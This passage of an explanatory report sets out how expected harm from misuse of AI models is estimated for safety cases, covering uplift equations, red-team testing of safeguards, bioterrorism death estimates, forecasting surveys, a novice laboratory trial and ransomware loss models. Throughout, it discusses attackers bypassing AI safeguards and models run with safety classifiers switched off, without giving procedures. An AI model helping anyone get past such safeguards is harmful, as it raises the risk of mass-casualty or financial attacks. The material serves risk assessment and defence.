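- *p_none(t)*, the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds if the developer does not release the model
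- *p_unprotected(t)*, the chance of success with a model that has no safeguards
- *p_protected(t)*, the chance of success with the model and its safeguards

Experts estimate the number of attempts, the distribution of time spent on them, the damage, and the success curve for attempts made without a model. They also use capability tests to help estimate the curve for the unprotected model. The developer calculates the curve for the protected model from the red team's results.

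The estimate of harm then follows from three equations:

*Risk with no model = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt*

*Risk with the protected model = a × D × ∫ p_protected(t) f(t) dt*

*Uplift = risk with the protected model − risk with no model*

The integral is the average chance of success across attempts of different lengths, with each length weighted by the share of attempts that last that long. The equations are a version of *E = N × P × h*, where *a* is the number of attempts, the integral is the probability of success and *D* is the harm per success.

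The first equation corrects Equation 2 in the paper, which uses the curve for the unprotected model where the paper's definitions call for the curve with no model. That is almost certainly a slip, because the paper defines the no-model curve but doesn't use it in any equation.

The remaining step is to calculate the protected curve:

*p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)*

Here *r* is a number of requests, *Q* is how many requests a novice makes per month to an unprotected model, and *E(r)* is the extra time that the safeguards add over those requests. Suppose a novice makes 100 requests a month. With an unprotected model, 200 requests take two months. If the safeguards add four months, the novice needs six months to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards stretch the success curve over a longer time without lowering it, so they reduce risk only because most attackers give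 up. An attacker with unlimited patience would eventually do as well as with the unprotected model.

The extra time differs between attackers, so the developer has to average the harm over the possible times. Using the average time instead would hide the few people who get through quickly, and they can account for a good part of the risk.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Novices make 20 attempts a year, and a successful attempt kills 10,000 people on average.

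| Time spent on the attempt | Share of attempts | Success with no model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 15% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 24 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.065% | 0.4% | 0.13% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 130 | 800 | 260 |

With no model, the average chance of success is 15% × 0.1% plus 5% × 1%, or 0.065%. Twenty attempts a year at this rate produce an expected 0.013 successes, which at 10,000 deaths per success is 130 expected deaths a year. The same calculation gives 800 with the unprotected model and 260 with the protected one.

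The protected model therefore adds 130 expected deaths a year. If T is 150, the case passes. Without safeguards, the model would add 670, and the case would fail.

As with the major outage discussed earlier, few real years would look like this average, because an attack succeeds only about once every 77 years with no model and about once every 38 years with the protected model.

The protected column comes from stretching the unprotected model's curve over a longer period. If success with the unprotected model rises in a straight line between the points in the table, it reaches 0.2% after two months. A six-month attempt on the protected model therefore makes two months of useful progress and loses four months to safeguards. By the same reasoning, a 24-month attempt loses 13.5 months.

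In the example, the misprint would put the unprotected curve in the baseline, making the risk with no model 800 deaths a year. The protected model would then appear to save 540 lives a year.

If *D* is three times larger, at 30,000 deaths, the protected model adds 390 expected deaths and the case fails, even though the model, the safeguards and the red team's results have not changed. The case already fails once *D* passes about 11,500, which is 15 percent above the original figure, and no expert can estimate the deaths from a hypothetical attack that precisely.

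### Tying the threshold to continued testing

An estimate made before release goes out of date because many more people can look for weaknesses once the model is public, and any of them may publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer follow three policies. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working for as long as the model is available, and gives the team access to whatever novices could find at the time. If it predicts from the evaluations that risk will exceed T, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

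With continued testing, a developer can convert a limit on expected deaths into a minimum number of hours that safeguards must add to an attempt, and check every week that they still do. In the worked example, expected deaths could rise by another 20 before reaching T. They would rise that much if the safeguards added about 4 percent less time to every attempt. Red-team results probably vary by more than 4 percent from month to month by chance alone, so a developer in this position would need stronger safeguards before it could use the threshold as an alarm.

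Anthropic already does something similar to the continued testing. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, it has paid outsiders since May 2025 to look for ways past its safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 100 of them take part in an average month. But the report does not commit the company to a fixed response time. The timing depends on factors such as how widely known a weakness is and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users. This flexibility is understandable, but without a deadline, a reviewer cannot calculate how much risk could build up before the company acts.

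### How quickly must a developer respond?

Clymer and colleagues test the one-month deadline with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a simulated deployment many times with randomly chosen details. In each run, novices begin their attempts on random dates. The safeguards fail completely on a date the developer chooses. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and then advance as fast as they would with an unprotected model. The simulation records each day's risk as an annual rate, meaning the expected yearly harm if that day's conditions lasted.

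With the paper's example settings, the rate takes three months to rise above T, because attackers who gain free access to the assistant still need time to carry out an attack. A developer that responds within one month, if necessary by restricting access, would therefore act in time.

The result depends on the settings, especially how far below T the model starts. The invented developer in the worked example would do much worse. On the day the safeguards fail, its model is adding 130 deaths a year. If success again rises linearly between the points in the table, the rate climbs by about 60 a month, passing T (150) after about ten days and reaching roughly 190 after a month. The developer's estimate was below T on the day of release, but a one-month response is too slow to keep it there. If T were 300, the developer would have almost three months to respond.

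If the risk exceeds T for a few weeks, the total for the year does not necessarily exceed T, because the simulation uses an annual rate. But repairing the safeguards does not erase what attackers have learned in the meantime, so the risk stays raised until their attempts end. The paper's pseudo-code overstates the risk after a failure because it adds an attacker's earlier progress to a figure that already includes it, so anyone who reuses the simulation should check the code.

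The simulation assumes that a failure of the safeguards doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when. This seems optimistic, because a widely shared way to bypass the safeguards might well tempt people who would otherwise have done nothing, and they would all start at about the same time.

The deadline offers little protection against quick attacks, because an attacker who needs only a few days with the model may do the harm before the developer notices the problem. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such threats as an open question, so their method probably doesn't cover many cyberattacks.

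Another claim in the safety case is that the safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is deployed. The evidence for this is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider seems both willing and able to remove the safeguards. This evidence does not cover mistakes inside the company, such as the lapse reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A red team that tests only the public product would miss such a lapse.

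### Testing the six assumptions

The uplift model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say openly that some of them are false:

- A novice can cause large-scale harm only by spending at least two weeks on the attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they occur evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt requires.
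- Attackers send a protected assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one.
- Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

They argue in defence that a developer can make every assumption conservative by choosing inputs so that any error overstates the risk. The worked example shows how much the estimate depends on those choices. Each row below changes only one input.

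| Change to the worked example | Deaths added per year | Below T = 150? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | Yes |
| The model attracts new attackers, so there are 30 attempts a year with it and 20 without | 260 | No |
| With the model, a tenth of all attackers persist for six months instead of one | 170 | No |
| Attacks made with the model kill 12,000 people on average instead of 10,000 | 182 | No |
| One-month attempts with the protected model succeed 0.1% of the time | 290 | No |
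| In one year out of ten, the safeguards do not work at all | 184 | No |
| Success with no model is 1.5% for 24-month attempts instead of 1% | 80 | Yes |

The equations assume that the model changes only the chance of success, while the number of attempts, the damage per success and the time attackers invest stay the same. Anterola and colleagues let AI change all three factors of the risk equation, although their main calculation for cyberattacks holds the harm per success fixed. Their approach seems more realistic, because a model that makes an attack look feasible could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and people who see progress may persist for longer.

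A developer can easily fix the equations by using separate values for the world with the model and the world without it. Finding evidence for those values is harder, because no laboratory test can show how many people would be tempted to misuse a model.

Assuming that safeguards only delay attackers can also overstate the risk. An attacker whose account is banned may be scared off entirely, but the equations count the ban only as a delay. Anthropic reports, from limited testing, that many methods of bypassing its safeguards also make the model's answers worse, often much worse. Grading the answers captures only part of this effect.

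**Independent attempts.** Whether attempts are independent matters little for T, because T is an average. Twenty attempts a year, each with a 0.13 percent chance of success, produce an average of 0.026 successes a year even if all the attackers follow the same plan. A shared plan changes how the successes are distributed, so there might be several in one year and none for a century. That distribution would matter a great deal for an exceedance limit, such as the sample objective of Buhl and colleagues.

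A second problem does affect the average. When one attacker finds a way past the safeguards and shares it, every attacker's chance of success rises at once. Red-team results from an ordinary month leave this out, so the figure of 0.13 percent would be too low. A developer could include some years in which the safeguards fail, as the table does, but it would then have to estimate how often such years occur.

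**One assumption is that causing harm takes at least two weeks of work.** Anthropic makes a similar assumption about biological weapons. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, because the work takes months. But it concedes that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, and says it can't take a confident view on this. In the worked example, 80 percent of attackers give up after a month and contribute nothing to the risk. Because there are so many of them, even a tiny chance of success in this group would more than double the harm the model adds.

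Attackers may not make the same requests at a fixed rate. An attacker who knows that each answer will take days of effort would presumably ask for the most valuable ones first. If a fifth of the requests provided most of the help, counting requests would overstate how effective the safeguards are. Clymer and colleagues partly offset this by letting the red team choose the easiest requests in any order, which real attackers can't do. But the easiest requests may not be the most useful.

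Attackers who spend most of the day on physical work plausibly gain little from extra requests, but this assumption seems much weaker for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on a simulated company network in which AI agents kept improving as testers allowed them more computation, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could then benefit from thousands of additional requests.

### How much rests on expert judgement

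The expected harm is proportional to *D*, which experts have to estimate from sources other than the tests of safeguards, such as past pandemics for biological attacks and records of financial losses for cyberattacks. The possible range is enormous. Anthropic cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19, roughly a thousand times the *D* in the worked example. With a *D* of 10 million, the same protected model would add 130,000 expected deaths a year.

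The safety case lists only "expert assessment" as evidence that experts have estimated the model's inputs conservatively and that the six assumptions are conservative. A reviewer who doubts the value of *D* can therefore examine only the experts' credentials and perhaps their reasoning. The case gives far more detail about the red team, whose results affect only one of the inputs.

The success curve for the unprotected model also relies on judgement, despite the capability tests behind it. In one trial, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unprotected model scored 63 percent on average and those with only the internet scored 25 percent, yet all the participants made critical errors. These scores don't measure the chance of carrying out a plan, and a plan that scores 63 percent might have no chance at all. Anthropic says it is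 hard to estimate from such results how much a model would help with a real project lasting months. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much practical know-how matters.

Experts need to estimate the curve with no model just as carefully. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-team reports rarely measure what motivated people could achieve with conventional tools such as a web search. Without that measurement, experts have to guess the baseline. An expert who overstates how dangerous novices already are raises the baseline and so lowers the harm attributed to the model, even though the estimate can seem cautious. In the last row of the table, for example, a higher baseline cuts the estimated added deaths from 130 to 80. To be conservative about uplift, an expert has to err high on the risk with the model and low on the risk without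 it.

### A toy model and what it is good for

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but that readers should treat its results with caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details. Conservative inputs can reduce the risk of underestimating harm, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution leads to "crying wolf" and burdens companies needlessly. Because the model multiplies its inputs, if experts double the number of attempts, the damage and the increase in success, each to be on the safe side, the 130 deaths in the worked example become 1,040.

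Their answer is persuasive unless someone uses the model to decide a close case. A developer without a model would still have to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, and would make much the same assumptions without writing them down. With the model, a critic can see that the decision depends on *D* or on people who give up after a month, and can dispute those assumptions. But comparing 130 with 150 is almost meaningless when a modest change to any of several inputs reverses the result. A pass would be more convincing if the estimate stayed below T across the whole range of inputs that reasonable experts defend.

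The percentage of added deaths that safeguards prevent depends on fewer assumptions than the number of deaths does. In the worked example, the safeguards prevent 540 of the 670 deaths that the unprotected model would add, or about 81 percent. If the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same with and without safeguards, they cancel out and don't affect this percentage. It still depends on the success curves and on how long attackers persist, but a developer can report it without first estimating how many people an attack would kill.

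A developer can also work backwards from T to find how good the safeguards would have to be. In the worked example, the safeguards may leave at most 22 percent of the unprotected model's added harm, or only about 7 percent if *D* is 30,000. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks. On their central assumptions, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of what it would be with public access to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, and to about 0.74 percent to keep it below $500 million. They took the $1 billion from California's law, although the law counts single incidents and their estimate is a yearly total. Both percentages also depend on an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and on the researchers' guesses about how access restrictions affect harm. They therefore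 call the percentages "audit targets" and do not claim that any existing restriction meets them.

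## How are deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks estimated?

In the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, experts estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per successful attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by GovAI researcher Luca Righetti, shows one way to estimate these numbers for biological attacks. Righetti starts from the result of a capability test, such as AI enabling more novices to make a virus in a laboratory, and calculates how many more people would die each year.

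His model covers "lone wolves", individuals or groups of up to five who try to cause an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years from a disease that spreads. He chose these attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, and AI could therefore help them the most. He leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so he regards his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

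### Six factors multiplied together

The model is a longer version of the risk equation:

*Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D*

- *A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to equip a laboratory.
- *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where they must obtain materials and avoid the police.
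- *R* is the share who would try in a given year.
- *E* is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.
- *D* is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

In the earlier notation, *A × R* is the number of attempts, *L × O × E* is the chance of success and *D* is the harm. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM graduates), and everyone else. The table gives his central values. Where there are two, the second is for a future in which AI is a capable laboratory coach and planner. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

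| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed in the real world (*O*) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

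Today's values give about 8 attacks in 1,000 years, most of them by PhDs. Righetti expects one release in five to cause an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent. With the more capable AI, there are about 57 attacks in 1,000 years, most of them by STEM graduates, and the annual probability of an epidemic is about 1.1 percent. His own simulations, which draw each input from a range, give 0.15 and 1.05 percent, respectively.

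The model's inputs are worth checking against the text before reuse. Righetti's summary tables label *O* as the share of people who "would still be caught", but he uses it as the share who succeed. He also gives the value of *O* for STEM graduates as 26, 33 and 50 percent in different places.

### Where the inputs come from

Righetti has good data for two of the factors. He estimates *A* from US statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world, and *D* from the record of natural epidemics. For the rest, he compares historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes, which are sets of similar events whose known frequency can be used to estimate an unknown one.

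Righetti estimated the chance of success in the laboratory at 1 percent for less skilled people and 20 percent for highly skilled people, based on three sources. In an earlier study, twelve experts had put the chance at 0 to 5 percent for novices and 55 to 75 percent for highly skilled people. A larger survey implied about 1 percent for STEM graduates and 11 percent for PhDs. Error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, suggested 0.02 percent for the less skilled group and 13 percent for the more skilled group.

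These rates depend on how long attackers persist, which Clymer and colleagues call *f(t)*. Righetti estimates from past plots and the survey that about a third of those who put in a month would put in three months, and 8 percent would put in a year. In the survey, about 85 percent of the successes among STEM graduates come from people who keep going for at least six months. To raise the overall rate much, AI would have to make success possible for people who now give up sooner.

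Estimates of the chance of real-world success depend heavily on the choice of reference class. A database of attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons records 263 successes in 581 attempts, but only 10 in 48 for individuals seeking biological agents. Righetti also looked at elaborate heists, of which 18 out of 23 succeeded, and at plots to assassinate US presidents, of which 2 out of 32 at least injured the target.

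**Intent.** Righetti counts roughly two cases in about 30 years in which a STEM graduate might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available, or 0.01 per million graduates per year. Assassination attempts on US presidents occur at a rate of about 0.1 per million Americans per year. He set the rate at 0.03 per million, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Some survey respondents gave answers as high as 100, but he suspects that they misread the question and treats the survey as an upper bound. He may well be right, but in his model, a rate of one per million among STEM graduates would by itself raise today's expected deaths from 2,000 a year to as many as 33,000.

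Righetti estimates the escalation factor by multiplying three judgements (40, 50 and 80 percent), which gives 16 percent, and rounds the result up to 20 percent. He relies heavily on private conversations with experts and withholds details that might help an attacker. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the estimate.

### What a ten-point rise would do

In Righetti's main scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make the virus within three months, and AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. The scenario has no safeguards, so the result corresponds to the "unprotected model" of the previous section.

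Eleven reviewers then made their own estimates. Six were specialists and five were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| | Epidemic probability per year, today | With AI | Expected deaths per year, today | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
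| All reviewers (median) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| Six specialists (median) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti's headline estimate is therefore 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The reviewers' figures support his less than they seem to, because the reviewers had read his numbers in a draft. The specialists' medians imply only about 2,000 additional deaths, although subtracting one median from another is a crude comparison. GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and about 10,000 deaths, which differ from the report's own headline figures.

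Much of the increase comes from assumptions other than the ten-point rise in the success rate of STEM graduates. If only that rate changes in the first table, from 1 to 11 percent, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16 to about 0.47 percent. The rest of the increase, to 1.1 percent, comes from assuming that AI would also double the success rate of PhDs, raise that of other people tenfold, and double the share of non-PhDs who try. These assumptions are plausible, but a trial with STEM graduates would not test them. Help with planning, the second condition, has no visible effect on the result because Righetti leaves *O* unchanged. He expects the lower ability of the people whom AI brings in to offset this help.

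In a scenario where AI also helps to find new dangerous viruses, he estimates 52,000 deaths a year.

Even the lower estimates are far above the limits that some safety researchers propose. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds almost 0.9 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic, which is roughly 90,000 times the limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sample objective. His figure is for all AI systems together, but no one could credibly claim that any known safeguard removes all but one part in 90,000 of a risk.

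### Why the largest epidemics dominate the average

Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Most of the sources he compares imply averages between 1 and 4.5 million. If he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

Suppose, for example, that 99 out of 100 epidemics kill 500,000 people each and the other one kills 200 million. The average is about 2.5 million deaths, and the large epidemic accounts for 80 percent of it. Halving the estimated probability of such an epidemic would cut the average by about 40 percent, and history offers very few cases from which to estimate that probability.

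It is also unclear whether a deliberate epidemic would resemble a natural one. An attacker might pick the virus that is easiest to make instead of the deadliest. But the mildest outcomes are less likely because an attacker is trying to do harm. Experts in the survey thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was much less likely than the record of natural epidemics implies.

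Righetti estimates 2,000 deaths a year, but multiplying the annual probability of 0.15 percent by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750. The figures probably differ because 2.5 million is an average, which the large epidemics raise, while 2,000 is the median of his simulations, which rare extremes hardly affect. Multiplying the added probability by the average gives about 22,000 extra deaths a year, nearly twice his headline estimate. The larger figure is the relevant one for a threshold T that limits expected harm.

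### Converting deaths to money

Righetti converts deaths into dollars using the "value of a statistical life", a standard tool of cost-benefit analysis based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. Righetti takes the $8.75 million figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. At that value, 12,000 deaths come to $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion. He leaves out illness, lost output and missed schooling.

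The conversion makes an epidemic comparable with a cyberattack or with the cost of safeguards. However, the value assigned to each death is American, while most of the deaths would presumably occur elsewhere, and governments of poorer countries generally use lower values. The $100 billion is also not a financial loss that would appear in anyone's accounts, so it would not count towards the $1 billion in property damage in the US state laws. Righetti says that his scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers both deaths and economic damage. The deaths support that claim better than the $100 billion does.

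### Asking experts for the probability directly

Researchers can also ask people for the final probability directly, instead of multiplying six factors. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. This is the larger survey that Righetti used for several of his inputs, so the two projects are not independent. The participants estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That threshold is higher than Righetti's 10,000 deaths, but the question is not limited to lone attackers.

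The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 percent, and 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the superforecasters' results as similar. However, according to one account of the full results, the superforecasters' median rose only from 0.38 to 0.7 percent for the same test, roughly doubling, while the experts' median rose fivefold.

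By the experts' estimates, safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A developer can't claim all of that reduction in a safety case, because it doesn't control the law on DNA sales.

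Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had forecast that the risk would be about 1.5 percent if this happened. When the institute later put a similar question to another group of 77 experts and superforecasters, their median answer was 0.3 percent, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. The comparison is loose because the people were different, but it suggests that the first group overestimated how much a test score would matter.

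### What a laboratory trial can supply

The second group's main task was to predict the outcome of an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks for five tasks that together model making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

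Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference is well within what chance would produce. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. So few people completed the tasks that the planned comparisons had little statistical power, so Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

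The forecasters' median predictions were far higher, at 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent, and superforecasters were closest, at 16 and 8 percent, although the groups were too small for firm conclusions. These overestimates raise some doubt about Righetti's model, because its inputs rely partly on specialists' views of how well novices would do.

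In that model, the trial provides evidence about *L* for STEM graduates. The pooled estimate for the three core tasks is a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Applying this ratio to the 1 percent in the first table, with 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and everything else unchanged, adds about 250 expected deaths a year, with a range from about 240 fewer to about 1,050 more. This increase is a small fraction of the headline figure, but the trial does not rule out the ten-point scenario, even for 2025 models, because the planned comparison allows for a true success rate with AI of up to about 17 percent, slightly more than ten points above the group without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

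The trial can't supply much else:

- It provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so it gives no evidence on *O* and may overstate what novices could do alone.
- It lasted eight weeks, whereas most of the successes that experts predict for STEM graduates come after six months or more.
- It included no experienced biologists, who account for most of today's risk in Righetti's model.
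- It could not measure whether AI makes people more willing to attempt an attack.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also said they would put the risk at 0.7 percent if a later trial found that 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore roughly double their estimate. This fits the model, in which raising the success rate of STEM graduates elevenfold triples the risk.

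No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find 7 percent succeeding with AI, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast models improve on biology tests. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. A developer releasing a model now can use the trial as a lower reference point and as a design to copy, but not as proof that its model gives little help.

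### Disputes over skill, history and intent

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made the general objection that existing studies were nascent, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency. Later disagreements have mostly been about three of the inputs.

**Hands-on skill.** Sceptics say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out procedures, even with supervision. Others replied that many of the standard examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, that techniques have become simpler since, and that some novices learn very fast. The trial's results partly support both sides. Strong test scores did not lead to finished work, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But more than half of the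 people without AI succeeded at the task that experts had expected to depend most on tacit knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 specialists, warns against overconfidence in either direction, because impressive answers may not lead to real ability and today's obstacles may not last.

Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist has yet used an infectious virus successfully. A sceptic can reasonably ask why anyone should expect thousands of deaths a year. One reply is that if the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.15 percent, there is a 93 percent chance of seeing none in 50 years, and even at 1 percent the chance is about 60 percent. So 50 years without one is too little evidence to distinguish Righetti's baseline from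 one ten times lower. Another reply is that attacks have been rare partly because they are difficult, and AI might make them easier. Public records also miss plots that failed early. For one toxin, they show about one incident every three years in the United States, while some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year. These replies show that the risk could be higher than the record suggests, but they are not evidence that it is.

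**Intent.** Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and an epidemic would also kill the people they claim to fight for. Bombs are easier, and lone attackers have usually preferred simple plots. But some extremist ideologies favour mass death, and people acting alone have fewer allies to protect. Intent may also depend on ability, since someone who expects to fail after a year of work might try if AI offered a fair chance of success in three months. In Righetti's model, increasing both ability and intent matters much more than increasing either alone. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if 10 percent of STEM graduates could make a virus, but would exceed 100,000 if one in a million of them also tried each year. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence on intent, but a developer writing a safety case cannot measure it, even by testing its model more thoroughly.

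## How are financial losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks estimated?

Thousands of cyberattacks succeed every year, so there are far more records for estimating losses from cyberattacks than for estimating deaths from bioterrorism. The harm from these attacks is mostly financial, although an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill people.

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published a method for estimating these losses and nine models built with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents the models. Each model follows the events of an attack in order, rather than the steps of an argument as a safety case does. Murray and colleagues suggest that a developer could still use a model's results as evidence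 in a safety case, for example to support a claim that it has identified and estimated all the main hazards.

### Six steps from a scenario to an annual loss

1. **Choose scenarios.** SaferAI combines types of attacker, target and attack. It keeps the combinations that are common and realistic and in which it expects AI to help, and drops near-duplicates.
2. **Split each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of an attempt, and the damage per success. SaferAI takes the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers try to achieve, and keeps only those where failure would stop the attack.
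3. **Set a baseline.** This is the value of each factor when attackers have no useful AI.
4. **Choose indicators.** An indicator is something measurable that shows how capable an AI model is. SaferAI considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. **Estimate uplift.** Experts say what each factor would become if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
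6. **Combine the factors.** A Monte Carlo simulation draws values from each expert's ranges and multiplies them, producing a range for the expected annual loss.

The attackers in the nine scenarios range from amateurs to the best-resourced state hackers. The last column of the table shows how the estimated loss changes when attackers have the best AI of late 2025.

| Scenario | Attacker | Estimated loss with AI |
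|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Rises most |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Rises |
| Stealing and selling passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 | Rises |
| Knocking a financial or internet company offline | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Rises |
| Ransomware against small companies | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Rises |
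| Ransomware against large companies | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Falls |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | A leading state hacking unit | Rises |
| Sabotage of a major power company | A leading state hacking unit | Rises |
| Theft of defence secrets | A top state's best unit | Falls |

The estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI model, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or are using an altered model with public weights. The estimates therefore correspond to the "unprotected model" in Clymer and colleagues' method. SaferAI suggests that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets such access.

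### One scenario without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* shows the full calculation for ransomware attacks on small companies. In this scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands money.

SaferAI starts from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. It assumes that 200 of them are ten-person gangs, that 40 percent of these gangs attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the gangs that do both get in by the route the scenario covers. That leaves about ten gangs, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 40.

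SaferAI estimates in three ways how many attacks each gang attempts a year. A gang's working time would allow about 150, past successes imply about 350, and a gang that needs a payment every month to stay together would make about 400. SaferAI settles on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

An attempted attack can fail at any of nine stages. SaferAI estimates the chance of success at each stage at between 50 and 90 percent, which gives an overall chance of 6.4 percent.

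A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. The average ransom is $550,000, but only about 30 percent of victims pay, so ransoms add $165,000 to the average. The annual loss is then

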